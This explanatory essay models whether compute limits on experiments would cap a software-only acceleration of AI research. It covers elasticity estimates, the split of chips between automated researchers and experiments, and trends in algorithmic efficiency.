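If σ is above 1, labor can substitute for experiments, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to the number of automated researchers. Progress accelerates if this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ equals 1, research effort grows only in proportion to labor raised to the power α, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches the ceiling, after which the pace can rise only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because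 human researchers alone would then already produce an explosion.

These conditions describe what happens in the end. With σ slightly below 1, research could still accelerate for a while first, because compute does not become the limiting input all at once. The pace keeps rising for as long as λ times labor's share of the formula exceeds β, where

labor's share = α × L^ρ ÷ [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]

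With equal weights, labor's share starts at a half and falls as labor grows. On Forethought's median estimates, research keeps accelerating only while that share stays above 0.42. The acceleration ends once labor has grown 5.4-fold if ρ = −0.2, or 2.3-fold if ρ = −0.4. Without any parallel penalty, it would last until labor had grown 243-fold or 16-fold, respectively. The acceleration can therefore end when research is still well below the ceiling. Research would still be faster than it is now, but each improvement in algorithms would speed it up by less than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slowed it down.

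### Why a cap makes cheap compute more valuable

The belief that compute will hold back automated research is a reason for optimism about cheap compute. If researchers are short of experiments, running more of them would help a great deal.

The next table gives the immediate effect on the pace of doubling one input, at today's level of labor and at a hundred times that level:

| ρ | Twice the compute, today's labor | Twice the compute, 100 times the labor | Twice the labor again, from 100 times |
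|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41× | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| −0.2 | 1.40× | 1.63× | 1.21× |
| −0.4 | 1.38× | 1.80× | 1.09× |

At ρ = −0.4, a laboratory with a hundred times today's labor would do research 80% faster if it doubled its compute, but only 9% faster if it doubled its labor. Ten times the compute would make its research about 6 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times for a laboratory with today's labor. As labor grows without limit, the speedup from doubling compute approaches a factor of two.

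The first column of results is nearly the same for every ρ, so a laboratory that carefully measured how doubling compute affected its research today would learn a lot about compute's weight but almost nothing about the ceiling. To estimate ρ, someone has to observe research with a very different mix of inputs.

A tight cap would also be a reason to use AI systems to work on hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it expands chip production. These loops could make progress accelerate even if the software loop stalls early, though they would start more gradually.

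### The case for a low ceiling

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for a tight limit in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They know of no good estimate of how well labor substitutes for experiments in AI research, so they look to other industries, where inputs are often complements. For example, the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.43 and a ceiling of about 5. At such a value, Erdil and Barnett write, software-only acceleration would fade before algorithms became even ten times as efficient.

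Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. The share calculation gives similar numbers. At ρ = −0.4, the acceleration ends after labor and algorithmic efficiency have together each grown by a factor of between 2.3 and 16. The conclusion is therefore about right if AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect.

Erdil and Barnett add two pieces of evidence from research itself. Among the areas of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest algorithmic progress, each at 3 to 4 times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Cobb-Douglas predicts the same pattern just as well as a formula with a ceiling does, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the pattern doesn't show how complementary the inputs are. They also note that scientists have been automating parts of their work for decades, with programming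 libraries, laboratory equipment and lately language models, without causing an explosion of discoveries. This is evidence about how well one research task substitutes for another, so it bears only indirectly on whether thinking can replace experiments.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, uses a simple model in which research labor is the only input. It warns that the model overstates the case for software-only acceleration if progress also needs experiments that do not get much cheaper. Its best data come from the chess program Stockfish, where the measured input is the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimated returns of 0.83 (standard error 0.15) are therefore closer to returns on experiments than to returns on research labor. They are weak evidence of what would happen if research labor multiplied while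 the number of tests stayed the same.

The economists Jones and Tonetti find the same mechanism in a model of automation across the whole economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Growth accelerates so slowly in their model that output in 2060 is only 19% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, because the tasks that people still perform limit output even after machines have taken over most tasks.

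The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reaches a skeptical conclusion without relying on manufacturing. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. On Forethought's medians, α × λ ÷ β is 1.2, so the loop is slightly stronger than it needs to be to sustain itself. If Naam measures strength in roughly the same way, the two estimates differ by a factor of 6 to 12, far more than a disagreement over the value of ρ near zero could explain. Naam acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

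The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, summarizes its arguments in a later essay, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to Smith, Naam argues that AI can so far automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speedup, that faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money, and that progress has not yet accelerated. The first and last claims describe conditions when Naam wrote. Within weeks, the last was in doubt, because a November report quoted by Smith gives METR's guess that AI caused most of an acceleration at Anthropic.

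The argument about compute and money is harder to answer, but it concerns β more than the ceiling. Ideas can require exponentially more resources to find while labor still substitutes well for chips, and in that case automated researchers could meet much of the growing requirement by thinking more. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive. Their finding is consistent with diminishing returns, whether or not there is a ceiling.

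Smith contrasts these arguments with the view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects automated research to advance as suddenly as AI did in mathematics, because both fields let a system practice on problems with checkable answers. The comparison doesn't account for the compute needed to check those answers, which is usually very little for a proof but possibly a great deal for a new way to train a large model.

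### Whether estimates from manufacturing apply

Davidson accepts that compute bottlenecks are among the best objections to software-only acceleration, but gives reasons to think that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's.

Those estimates are uncertain because elasticities are hard to measure even in a factory, and the data usually cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold. Forecasts of automated research apply the same elasticity to increases of a thousandfold or more. Whitfill agrees that σ may not stay constant as the industry grows and AI labor replaces human labor. This is an equally good reason to distrust a ceiling of 5.7 and to distrust Cobb-Douglas at that scale, so it widens the range of possible ceilings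 without showing that the true one is high.

Estimated elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms short of capital cannot do much with extra workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix. In Forethought's version of the argument, automated researchers think so fast that they could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. In the extreme case, which Davidson credits to Greenblatt, they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running experiments. Nobody thinks this is practical, but it shows that the assumption of a hard ceiling cannot be exactly right.

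This adjustment may be slow, because a laboratory probably has to run experiments to find research methods that need fewer of them and to check that the results hold up. Not all growth economists expect the weak links to disappear with time, either. Jones's model with Tonetti covers the next 75 years and keeps the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 throughout.

Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two AI forecasters, who asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company instead of the median one. The median answer was 6 times, which exceeds the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 even without adding researchers or making them think faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, either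 ρ is higher than −0.4 or better judgment is not equivalent to more labor.

Davidson gives more weight to the implausibility of a low ceiling on research speed. With unlimited labor, a laboratory could design experiments much better, make them smaller, stop each one as soon as the answer was clear, and optimize all its software. A washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent of these improvements. Davidson finds a maximum speedup below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which leads to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. But this argument derives ρ from an opinion about how fast research could go, so it cannot persuade someone who does not share that opinion. Davidson acknowledges this and thinks it worth exploring whether a skeptic could defend a low maximum speed.

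Davidson's highest-ranked argument is that CES describes a chain only as strong as its weakest link, whereas researchers can choose among several routes to better AI. They can extrapolate from small tests, improve the tools and prompts around an existing model, or have models generate better training data. A shortage of compute would have to block all of these routes to stop progress. This argument is persuasive for the next few improvements but less so for a long series of them, since a laboratory that starts with the routes that need the least compute will exhaust those first. The usefulness of small tests also depends on how many improvements are scale-dependent. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss what such improvements mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

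Another counterargument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This argument holds unless researchers need near-frontier experiments, which grow with the largest training runs.

Davidson concludes that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, bottlenecks would make little difference while total research labor was 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but a large difference beyond about 100,000 times. The claim that they would make little difference is more accurate at 10 times than at 1,000. With 10 times the labor, the formula gives a pace of 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0. With 1,000 times, it gives 10 and 32, a threefold difference.

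Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a very large software-only acceleration despite compute bottlenecks. This means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year on existing hardware. Erdil and Barnett consider this unlikely by default but do not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. As Davidson recognizes, the two sides may give similar probabilities, though they disagree about most of the reasons.

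### Whether today's mix of inputs is special

Greenblatt's more basic objection is that the ceiling is a multiple of today's pace, which depends on how much labor laboratories happen to have. Suppose a world had the same chips but only one AI researcher, who thought ten times as slowly as people do here. Someone there could set L to 1, choose ρ = −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than 6 times as fast. Real laboratories already progress much more than 6 times as fast as that world would. Because the formula treats labor and compute alike, a laboratory with today's staff and only an abacus could similarly conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

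Davidson replies that neither laboratory would be justified in giving researchers and chips equal weights. The lone researcher could not use the chips already there, so a second researcher would help far more than another chip, which would add nothing. Real laboratories pay very high salaries and also want more chips, which suggests that both inputs matter now. This answers the thought experiment fairly well. Laboratories shift money towards whichever input buys more research, so it is not surprising that they are near a balance between the two.

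The historical evidence against a strongly negative ρ is harder to dismiss. Greenblatt points out that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while labor has grown by perhaps three or four, so the ratio of compute to labor has risen at least 10,000-fold. If the two inputs have equal weight today, the formula implies that at ρ = −0.4, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 1.5%, and hiring anyone would have been nearly pointless. At ρ = −0.2, the gain would have been 9%, which is low but less absurd.

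Davidson found this argument compelling and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2 for the simple formula. The argument is weaker if E counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude. Price changes also make the history harder to interpret. Chips have become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the two were complements. Whitfill and Wu use prices to estimate σ from laboratories' spending and get opposite answers depending on how they define E.

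*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) turns the baseline objection into a comparison of three imaginary companies. Each has the same total computing to spend, 10 million H100-years, where one H100-year is one chip running for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
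| Their quality | All at the median of a leading laboratory | A normal mix | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp is a leading lab in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same lab with 200,000 automated researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. SlowCorp is a version with much less labor, and the gap between it and NormalCorp is about as large as the gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much labor makes research 10 times slower, gaining as much should make it about 10 times faster. The best guess for AutomatedCorp is around 20 times faster.

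Calculating the ρ implied by these guesses requires an estimate of how much labor AutomatedCorp has gained. This calculation assumes a harsh parallel penalty, under which having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to only about a 3-fold gain in speed. The workers are also 50 times faster, so the total gain in labor is about 160-fold. If better researchers add another factor of six, the total is close to 1,000-fold. A 10-fold speedup then implies a ρ of about −0.2, and a 20-fold speedup implies about −0.08. Both values are within Davidson's range.

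But the step from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp relies on symmetry, and symmetry is what a skeptic denies. Start from equal weights and change labor a hundredfold in each direction:

| ρ | Pace with a hundredth of the labor | Pace with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times slower | 10 times faster |
| −0.2 | 17 times slower | 6 times faster |
| −0.4 | 26 times slower | 4 times faster |

Only a Cobb-Douglas production function makes slowing researchers down by some factor reduce progress in the same proportion as speeding them up by that factor would increase it. Someone who believes in a low ceiling on progress can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be crippled by its slower researchers and still expect little from AutomatedCorp's faster ones. *Slow corporations* illustrates this reply with a farm, where losing most of the water ruins the wheat but a hundred times as much water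 hardly improves it. It answers that AI research has stayed productive through enormous changes in compute, and that companies cannot pay for employees who think 50 times as fast, so the benefits need not run out at human speed. Beings who thought 50 times as slowly as people could have the same debate, and they would be wrong to conclude that faster thinking was useless.

One commenter objects that research practices have adapted to today's ratio of labor to compute. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way to use them. A laboratory that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its routine tests and developed ways to train a model in a single day. It would still lag behind NormalCorp, but the commenter finds it impossible to guess by how much. This objection weakens the comparison considerably, because some of SlowCorp's imagined failure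 comes from the suddenness of the change. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, but it would have 50 years of working time to adapt.

Another commenter expects a thousand research groups to keep finding the same twenty insights, and so prefers an estimate of 10 times to one of 20. The comparison already includes a penalty for working in parallel, but nobody has measured how large that penalty would be for 200,000 automated researchers. The post acknowledges that experiments in which a laboratory varied its labor and measured its progress could give better evidence than intuition.

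## When AI researchers and their experiments share the same chips

An automated researcher needs chips to think with. While the stock of chips is fixed, every chip that runs a researcher is one fewer for experiments. Whitfill and Wu count the researchers like this:

number of automated researchers = A × K ÷ c

K is the inference compute the laboratory uses for research, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when the technology first appears. A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at that moment. A laboratory can get more AI researchers by buying chips, taking chips from experiments, or finding better algorithms.

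### The best division

Suppose that research effort follows Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experiment compute, and that AI systems do all the work. If a share s of the research chips runs researchers and the rest run experiments, effort is proportional to

s^0.55 × (1 − s)^0.45

The division is best when moving a chip from one use to the other gains nothing. One more chip is worth 0.55 ÷ s in extra labor or 0.45 ÷ (1 − s) in extra experiments. These are equal when s is 0.55, so the laboratory should run researchers on 55% of its chips and experiments on 45%. This is an example of the rule from Cunningham and colleagues that each input's best share of spending equals its exponent.

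A laboratory loses little if it divides its chips between AI researchers and experiments slightly wrong. Any share between 40% and 70% gives at least 95% of the best possible effort. At 20% the loss is about a quarter, and at 1% it is 84%.

Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 applies to how fast researchers work, but adding copies helps less than adding speed. To account for this, Greenblatt raises the number of copies to the power 0.7 in an online appendix, *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*. This lowers the exponent on inference compute to 0.385 and the best share of compute to spend on inference to 46%.

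Human staff make a larger difference. Whitfill and Wu assume that people and automated researchers can do each other's work, so that their labor simply adds up. Let h be the human staff's labor, divided by the labor that AI systems could supply if they occupied every research chip. The best share for inference is then

s = 0.55 − 0.45 × h

If h is above 1.22, the laboratory should use all its chips for experiments and have people do the thinking. At h = 1.2, AI researchers should get 1% of the chips. If they become twice as efficient, h falls to 0.6 and their best share rises to 28%. The compute used for automated research can therefore grow very quickly after a modest improvement in the AI systems.

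### More researchers or more thought

Existing chips could already run a very large number of automated researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much compute to run as today's systems do.

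Greenblatt considers the objection that each of these researchers would have hardly any compute for experiments. If 20% of the chips ran researchers, each researcher would have only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. For OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, the central estimate implies about a dozen researchers on each chip that runs them. Each researcher would then have a third of a chip for experiments, and at 25% utilization it could run one trial of 10²² operations about every four years. Researchers could pool their chips, but most would still spend nearly all their time on other researchers' experiments.

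Greenblatt thinks this concern is somewhat important, but that AI research labor could still grow by several orders of magnitude. The concern also matters less if labs use their inference compute to run smarter AI researchers rather than more of them.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gives some evidence that extra thought helps. It scores research by a compute multiplier, roughly the factor by which a researcher's choices make compute go further. It tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with the number of tokens across the four settings.

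So a laboratory that can't run as many experiments as it wants can get more out of each one by using more compute for inference. But the test covers only one model, and every version of the research formula predicts some gain from extra labor, including the versions where that gain has a low limit.

### Why more chips differ from better algorithms

Suppose a fully automated laboratory doubles its research chips and keeps the same division. It now has twice as many researchers and twice as much experiment compute. In the CES formula from the discussion of ceilings, the factor of two comes out of the brackets:

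[α × (2L)^ρ + (1−α) × (2E)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 2 × [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Research effort doubles for any ρ, and so for any elasticity of substitution, σ. People should agree on this whether they think experiments will severely limit automated research or hardly matter.

With human researchers, the same doubling of chips raises effort by only 37% under Greenblatt's exponents, because the number of people stays the same. If AI systems supply half the labor, the doubling raises effort by 71%. Cheaper compute therefore becomes more valuable to research as AI takes over more of the work, provided the laboratory gets more chips as a result of the lower price.

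Better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips are different. They let each chip run more researchers, but they do not necessarily let it run more experiments, so the value of σ matters a great deal. The following figures start from the 55/45 division and let the laboratory divide its chips again after each improvement:

| ρ | Effort after doubling all chips | Effort after doubling researchers per chip, at the start | The same doubling, after a 100-fold gain | Best share for researchers after the 100-fold gain |
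|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 1.46× | 1.46× | 55% |
| −0.2 | 2× | 1.45× | 1.27× | 36% |
| −0.4 | 2× | 1.44× | 1.17× | 25% |

When σ is below 1 and AI researchers need less compute to run, the laboratory moves chips from them to experiments, which are now the scarcer input. This raises the ceiling on research effort, but only by a factor of 2.2, because experiments started with 45% of the chips and can at most get all of them. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling rises from about 7 times the starting effort to 16.

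More chips also produce a larger lasting gain under full automation. In the earlier example, where only experiment compute doubled and β and λ were both 1, the gain was 37%. If the compute for AI researchers also doubles, and better algorithms then multiply those researchers further, the eventual gain at σ = 1 is about 4.7-fold, as long as the stock of chips keeps growing.

### What the result assumes

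In the model, doubling the chips doubles research effort. This result depends on several assumptions, and nobody has tested it on an automated laboratory.

Human labor must be negligible, because even a few essential tasks that still need people can hold back the rest, however many chips the laboratory adds.

Doubling both inputs must also double research effort, which economists call constant returns to scale. Whitfill and Wu assume this, and Cunningham and colleagues argue that the assumption doesn't restrict the model, because the exponent λ can account for any waste from working in parallel. However, if λ is below 1, the pace of progress rises by less than effort does. If the penalty for working in parallel applies only to copies of researchers, as in Greenblatt's appendix, doubling the chips multiplies effort by 1.78.

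The argument assumes that the number of useful experiments grows with the compute available for them. This assumption fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments and final training runs also double in size, because the laboratory would then have twice as many researchers but the same number of experiments. More chips would then have the same effect on research as better algorithms do in the table, and σ would matter again.

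Finally, the laboratory must be able to use its chips for either purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, gives some evidence of flexibility. In August, new security restrictions limited work on a model called Astra, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of its class fell by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The researchers were moving chips between models within one kind of training, which is probably easier than moving them between training and inference.

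### Efficiency and capability

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can already do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli models the period in which AI can do some research tasks and people must do the rest. In this period, AI can improve in two ways. Capability gains increase the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency gains increase how much work each chip does on the tasks AI can already do, and doing those tasks better also counts as an efficiency gain.

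Tadepalli separates the two because adding up researchers can give absurd results. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Software-only acceleration requires gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that only people can do hold research back. Gains in capability alone let AI take over some of those tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its supply of automated labor does not grow.

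Tadepalli estimates how fast efficiency is growing by combining measurements of training efficiency with measurements of the inference cost of reaching a fixed test score. The estimate is about 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with about 2.4-fold for research staff. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07, which puts efficiency barely above the threshold for acceleration.

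Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI automates research tasks from shortest to longest and that long tasks become rarer at a steady rate. Under these assumptions, each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After adjusting for growth that came from more compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

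Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions for software-only acceleration held in 49% of them. In another 37%, efficiency alone grew too slowly. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli points out, it is not the probability of an acceleration.

The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is growing. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The published estimates of the rate range from about 1.1-fold a year, counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale, to 3.2-fold a year.

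The model includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, although Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Adding experiment compute would make acceleration harder unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. At σ = 1 with Greenblatt's exponents, efficiency returns would have to exceed 1.8 instead of 1. That is within Tadepalli's range, which reaches 2.52, but far above the central estimate. With σ below 1, sustained acceleration would be impossible in practice. However, the model assumes that AI never takes over every task, and it includes little benefit from AI choosing research directions better than any person could. Both assumptions could make its estimate of the chance of acceleration too low.

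### How fast laboratories are moving chips to AI researchers

Little public data exists on how much research compute goes to running AI researchers, but OpenAI's figures show that the amount is growing very fast. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

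Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, read the earlier medians off OpenAI's chart as near zero in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June. The median then quadrupled by late August. Willison's best guess is that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) puts the heaviest tenth of users at around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer.

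These amounts overstate OpenAI's own costs, since its prices to developers normally include a profit. But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, also reported a measure based on chips. The share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so we can infer little about its current size from the increase. Agents' token use across the whole company grew about 22-fold over the same period.

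The laboratory is still far from fully automated. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, but they did very little of the high-level planning. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Under those conditions, doubling the chips would much less than double research effort.

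*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track how they divide their compute, because a shift towards internal inference, especially relative to inference for customers, could be a sign that AI is doing more of the research. This measure makes sense while AI systems are replacing people, but it could mislead once they do most of the work. If σ is below 1, a laboratory should respond to more efficient AI researchers by moving chips back to experiments, so the share used for inference could fall while automation continued.

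## Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Readers of the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's paper objected to its assumption that better algorithms multiply only the automated researchers. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper too, algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplies both inputs in the CES formula and comes out of the brackets, just as a doubling of chips does:

[α × (A × L)^ρ + (1−α) × (A × E)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

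L and E are now the labor and experiments that the chips would supply at the starting level of efficiency. Doubling A doubles research effort whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ, and the pace of progress is proportional to A^(λ−β). Software-only acceleration therefore requires only that λ exceed β, as it otherwise does when σ is above 1. With Forethought's median values, each doubling of A would raise the pace by 27%, even if σ is below 1.

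### How fast algorithms are improving

The simplest measure is the cost of reaching a fixed older result, such as GPT-2's loss. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut this cost 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At constant chip prices, a run that cost $200,000 with 2019 methods would cost less than $300 with 2026 methods. A laboratory that only trained models as good as GPT-2 could therefore run 700 times as many experiments on the same chips.

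Laboratories rarely need to reproduce GPT-2, so other estimates cover broader capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale for comparing models tested on different benchmarks. They assume that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gives each model a single capability number. They then estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same number. A February 2026 review of software progress by Epoch AI lists three estimates of this annual reduction from their work, ranging from 6-fold to 20-fold depending on the method.

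*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by a factor of 7.5 over roughly 19 months. The estimate is based on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

| What stays fixed | Growth in efficiency per year | Reported range |
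|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's pretraining loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5× | None given |
| MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | about 3.5× | None given |
| Combined benchmark capability, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Combined benchmark capability, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Combined benchmark capability, ordinary regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Capability, including post-training (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× |

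The ranges are wide because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took to train, and because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. With so few data points, comparing one pair of models can give an absurd estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall 240-million-fold in a year. Statistical models avoid such results but often rely on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made one earlier estimate of progress up to nine times too fast.

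Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 is evidence for the opposite conclusion. If outsiders overestimated the compute used for recent Claude models in particular, they also underestimated how efficient recent algorithms are.

It seems safe to say that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of several each year. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, while the compute used to train the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The savings from better algorithms therefore help research only if researchers can learn what they need from models that are no longer at the frontier.

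### Counting near-frontier experiments

Many researchers doubt that they can. On this view, a useful experiment has to be reasonably close in size to the model the laboratory wants to improve, and that model keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu turn the idea into a count:

near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Training compute here means the compute the laboratory uses to train its frontier models. The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. It is 1 if they can learn only from full-sized runs, and 1,000 if they can get reliable answers from runs a thousandth of the size.

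Suppose a final run takes 10²⁶ operations, or about $280 million at the chip prices used for the table of run sizes, and the laboratory uses nine times as much compute for experiments. (OpenAI's proportions in 2024 were similar.) The laboratory can then afford 9 experiments a year if x is 1, 900 at $2.8 million each if x is 100, or 9,000 at $280,000 each if x is 1,000. People who disagree about x may therefore disagree about whether researchers can run a handful of useful tests a year or thousands.

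The next table starts from x = 100 and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Research compute (10²⁶ operations) | Final run (10²⁶ operations) | x | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 100 | 900 |
| Twice the chips, same division | 18 | 2 | 100 | 900 |
| Twice the chips, all extra compute to experiments | 19 | 1 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Algorithms twice as efficient, same division | 9 | 1 | 100 | 900 |
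| Algorithms twice as efficient, final run halved | 9.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Better extrapolation | 9 | 1 | 200 | 1,800 |

If research compute and training compute grow in the same proportion, the laboratory can still run 900 experiments. After five years of fourfold annual growth, it would have about a thousand times as much compute, but each experiment would also be about a thousand times as large. Better algorithms don't change the number of experiments either, because they make research compute and training compute more effective in the same proportion.

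A laboratory can run more near-frontier experiments when its research compute grows faster than its final training run. It can arrange this by not improving its best model for a while and using algorithmic gains to shrink the final run, so that near-frontier experiments need less compute too. Commercial pressure makes this unattractive to a company with rivals. It would be more attractive to a laboratory that expected better algorithms to bring benefits soon.

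There are signs that research compute and the compute used for final training runs have already stopped growing together. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Some of the new chips were used to serve customers and run AI agents, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how its largest runs have changed in size. But if final runs have grown more slowly than research budgets, labs have been running more near-frontier experiments, and cheaper compute has helped them do so.

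A large x gives a laboratory many more experiments, but Whitfill and Wu show that a constant x, whatever its size, changes neither the conditions for software-only acceleration nor their regression estimates of σ. An x that keeps rising could loosen the limit, for instance if automated researchers become better than people at extrapolating from small runs.

### Improvements that grow with scale

A small run correctly measures the gain from a new algorithm when that gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) describes the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs C ÷ f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. If f(C) rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a small run underestimates its gain at larger scales.

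The researchers took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time back to an older or simpler version. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training, and the method of encoding each word's position. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The gains also overlapped, so moving from an older type of network to the modern transformer brought a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

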